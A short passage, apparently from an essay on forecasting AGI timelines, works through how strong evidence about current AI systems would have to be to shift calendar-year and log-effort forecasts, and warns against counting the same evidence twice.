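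How much this should raise the forecast depends on how much more likely we would be to see such systems if AGI were less than ten years away than if it weren't. If we would be ten times as likely, the odds are multiplied by ten, which raises the calendar-year forecast from 2.6% to 21% and the log-effort forecast from 5% to 34%. Evidence that strong changes the forecast much more than switching between those two units does. To reach even odds of AGI by the end of 2036, the evidence would have to be 37 times as likely if AGI were that close than if it weren't, starting from the calendar-year forecast, or 19 times as likely, starting from the log-effort forecast.

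The 20% forecast would need evidence only four times as likely, but it already includes part of that evidence. Research effort can double every year for a decade only if AI systems are good enough to do most of the research. A forecaster who assumes this growth because today's systems are so capable, and then raises the forecast for the same reason, has counted that evidence twice.
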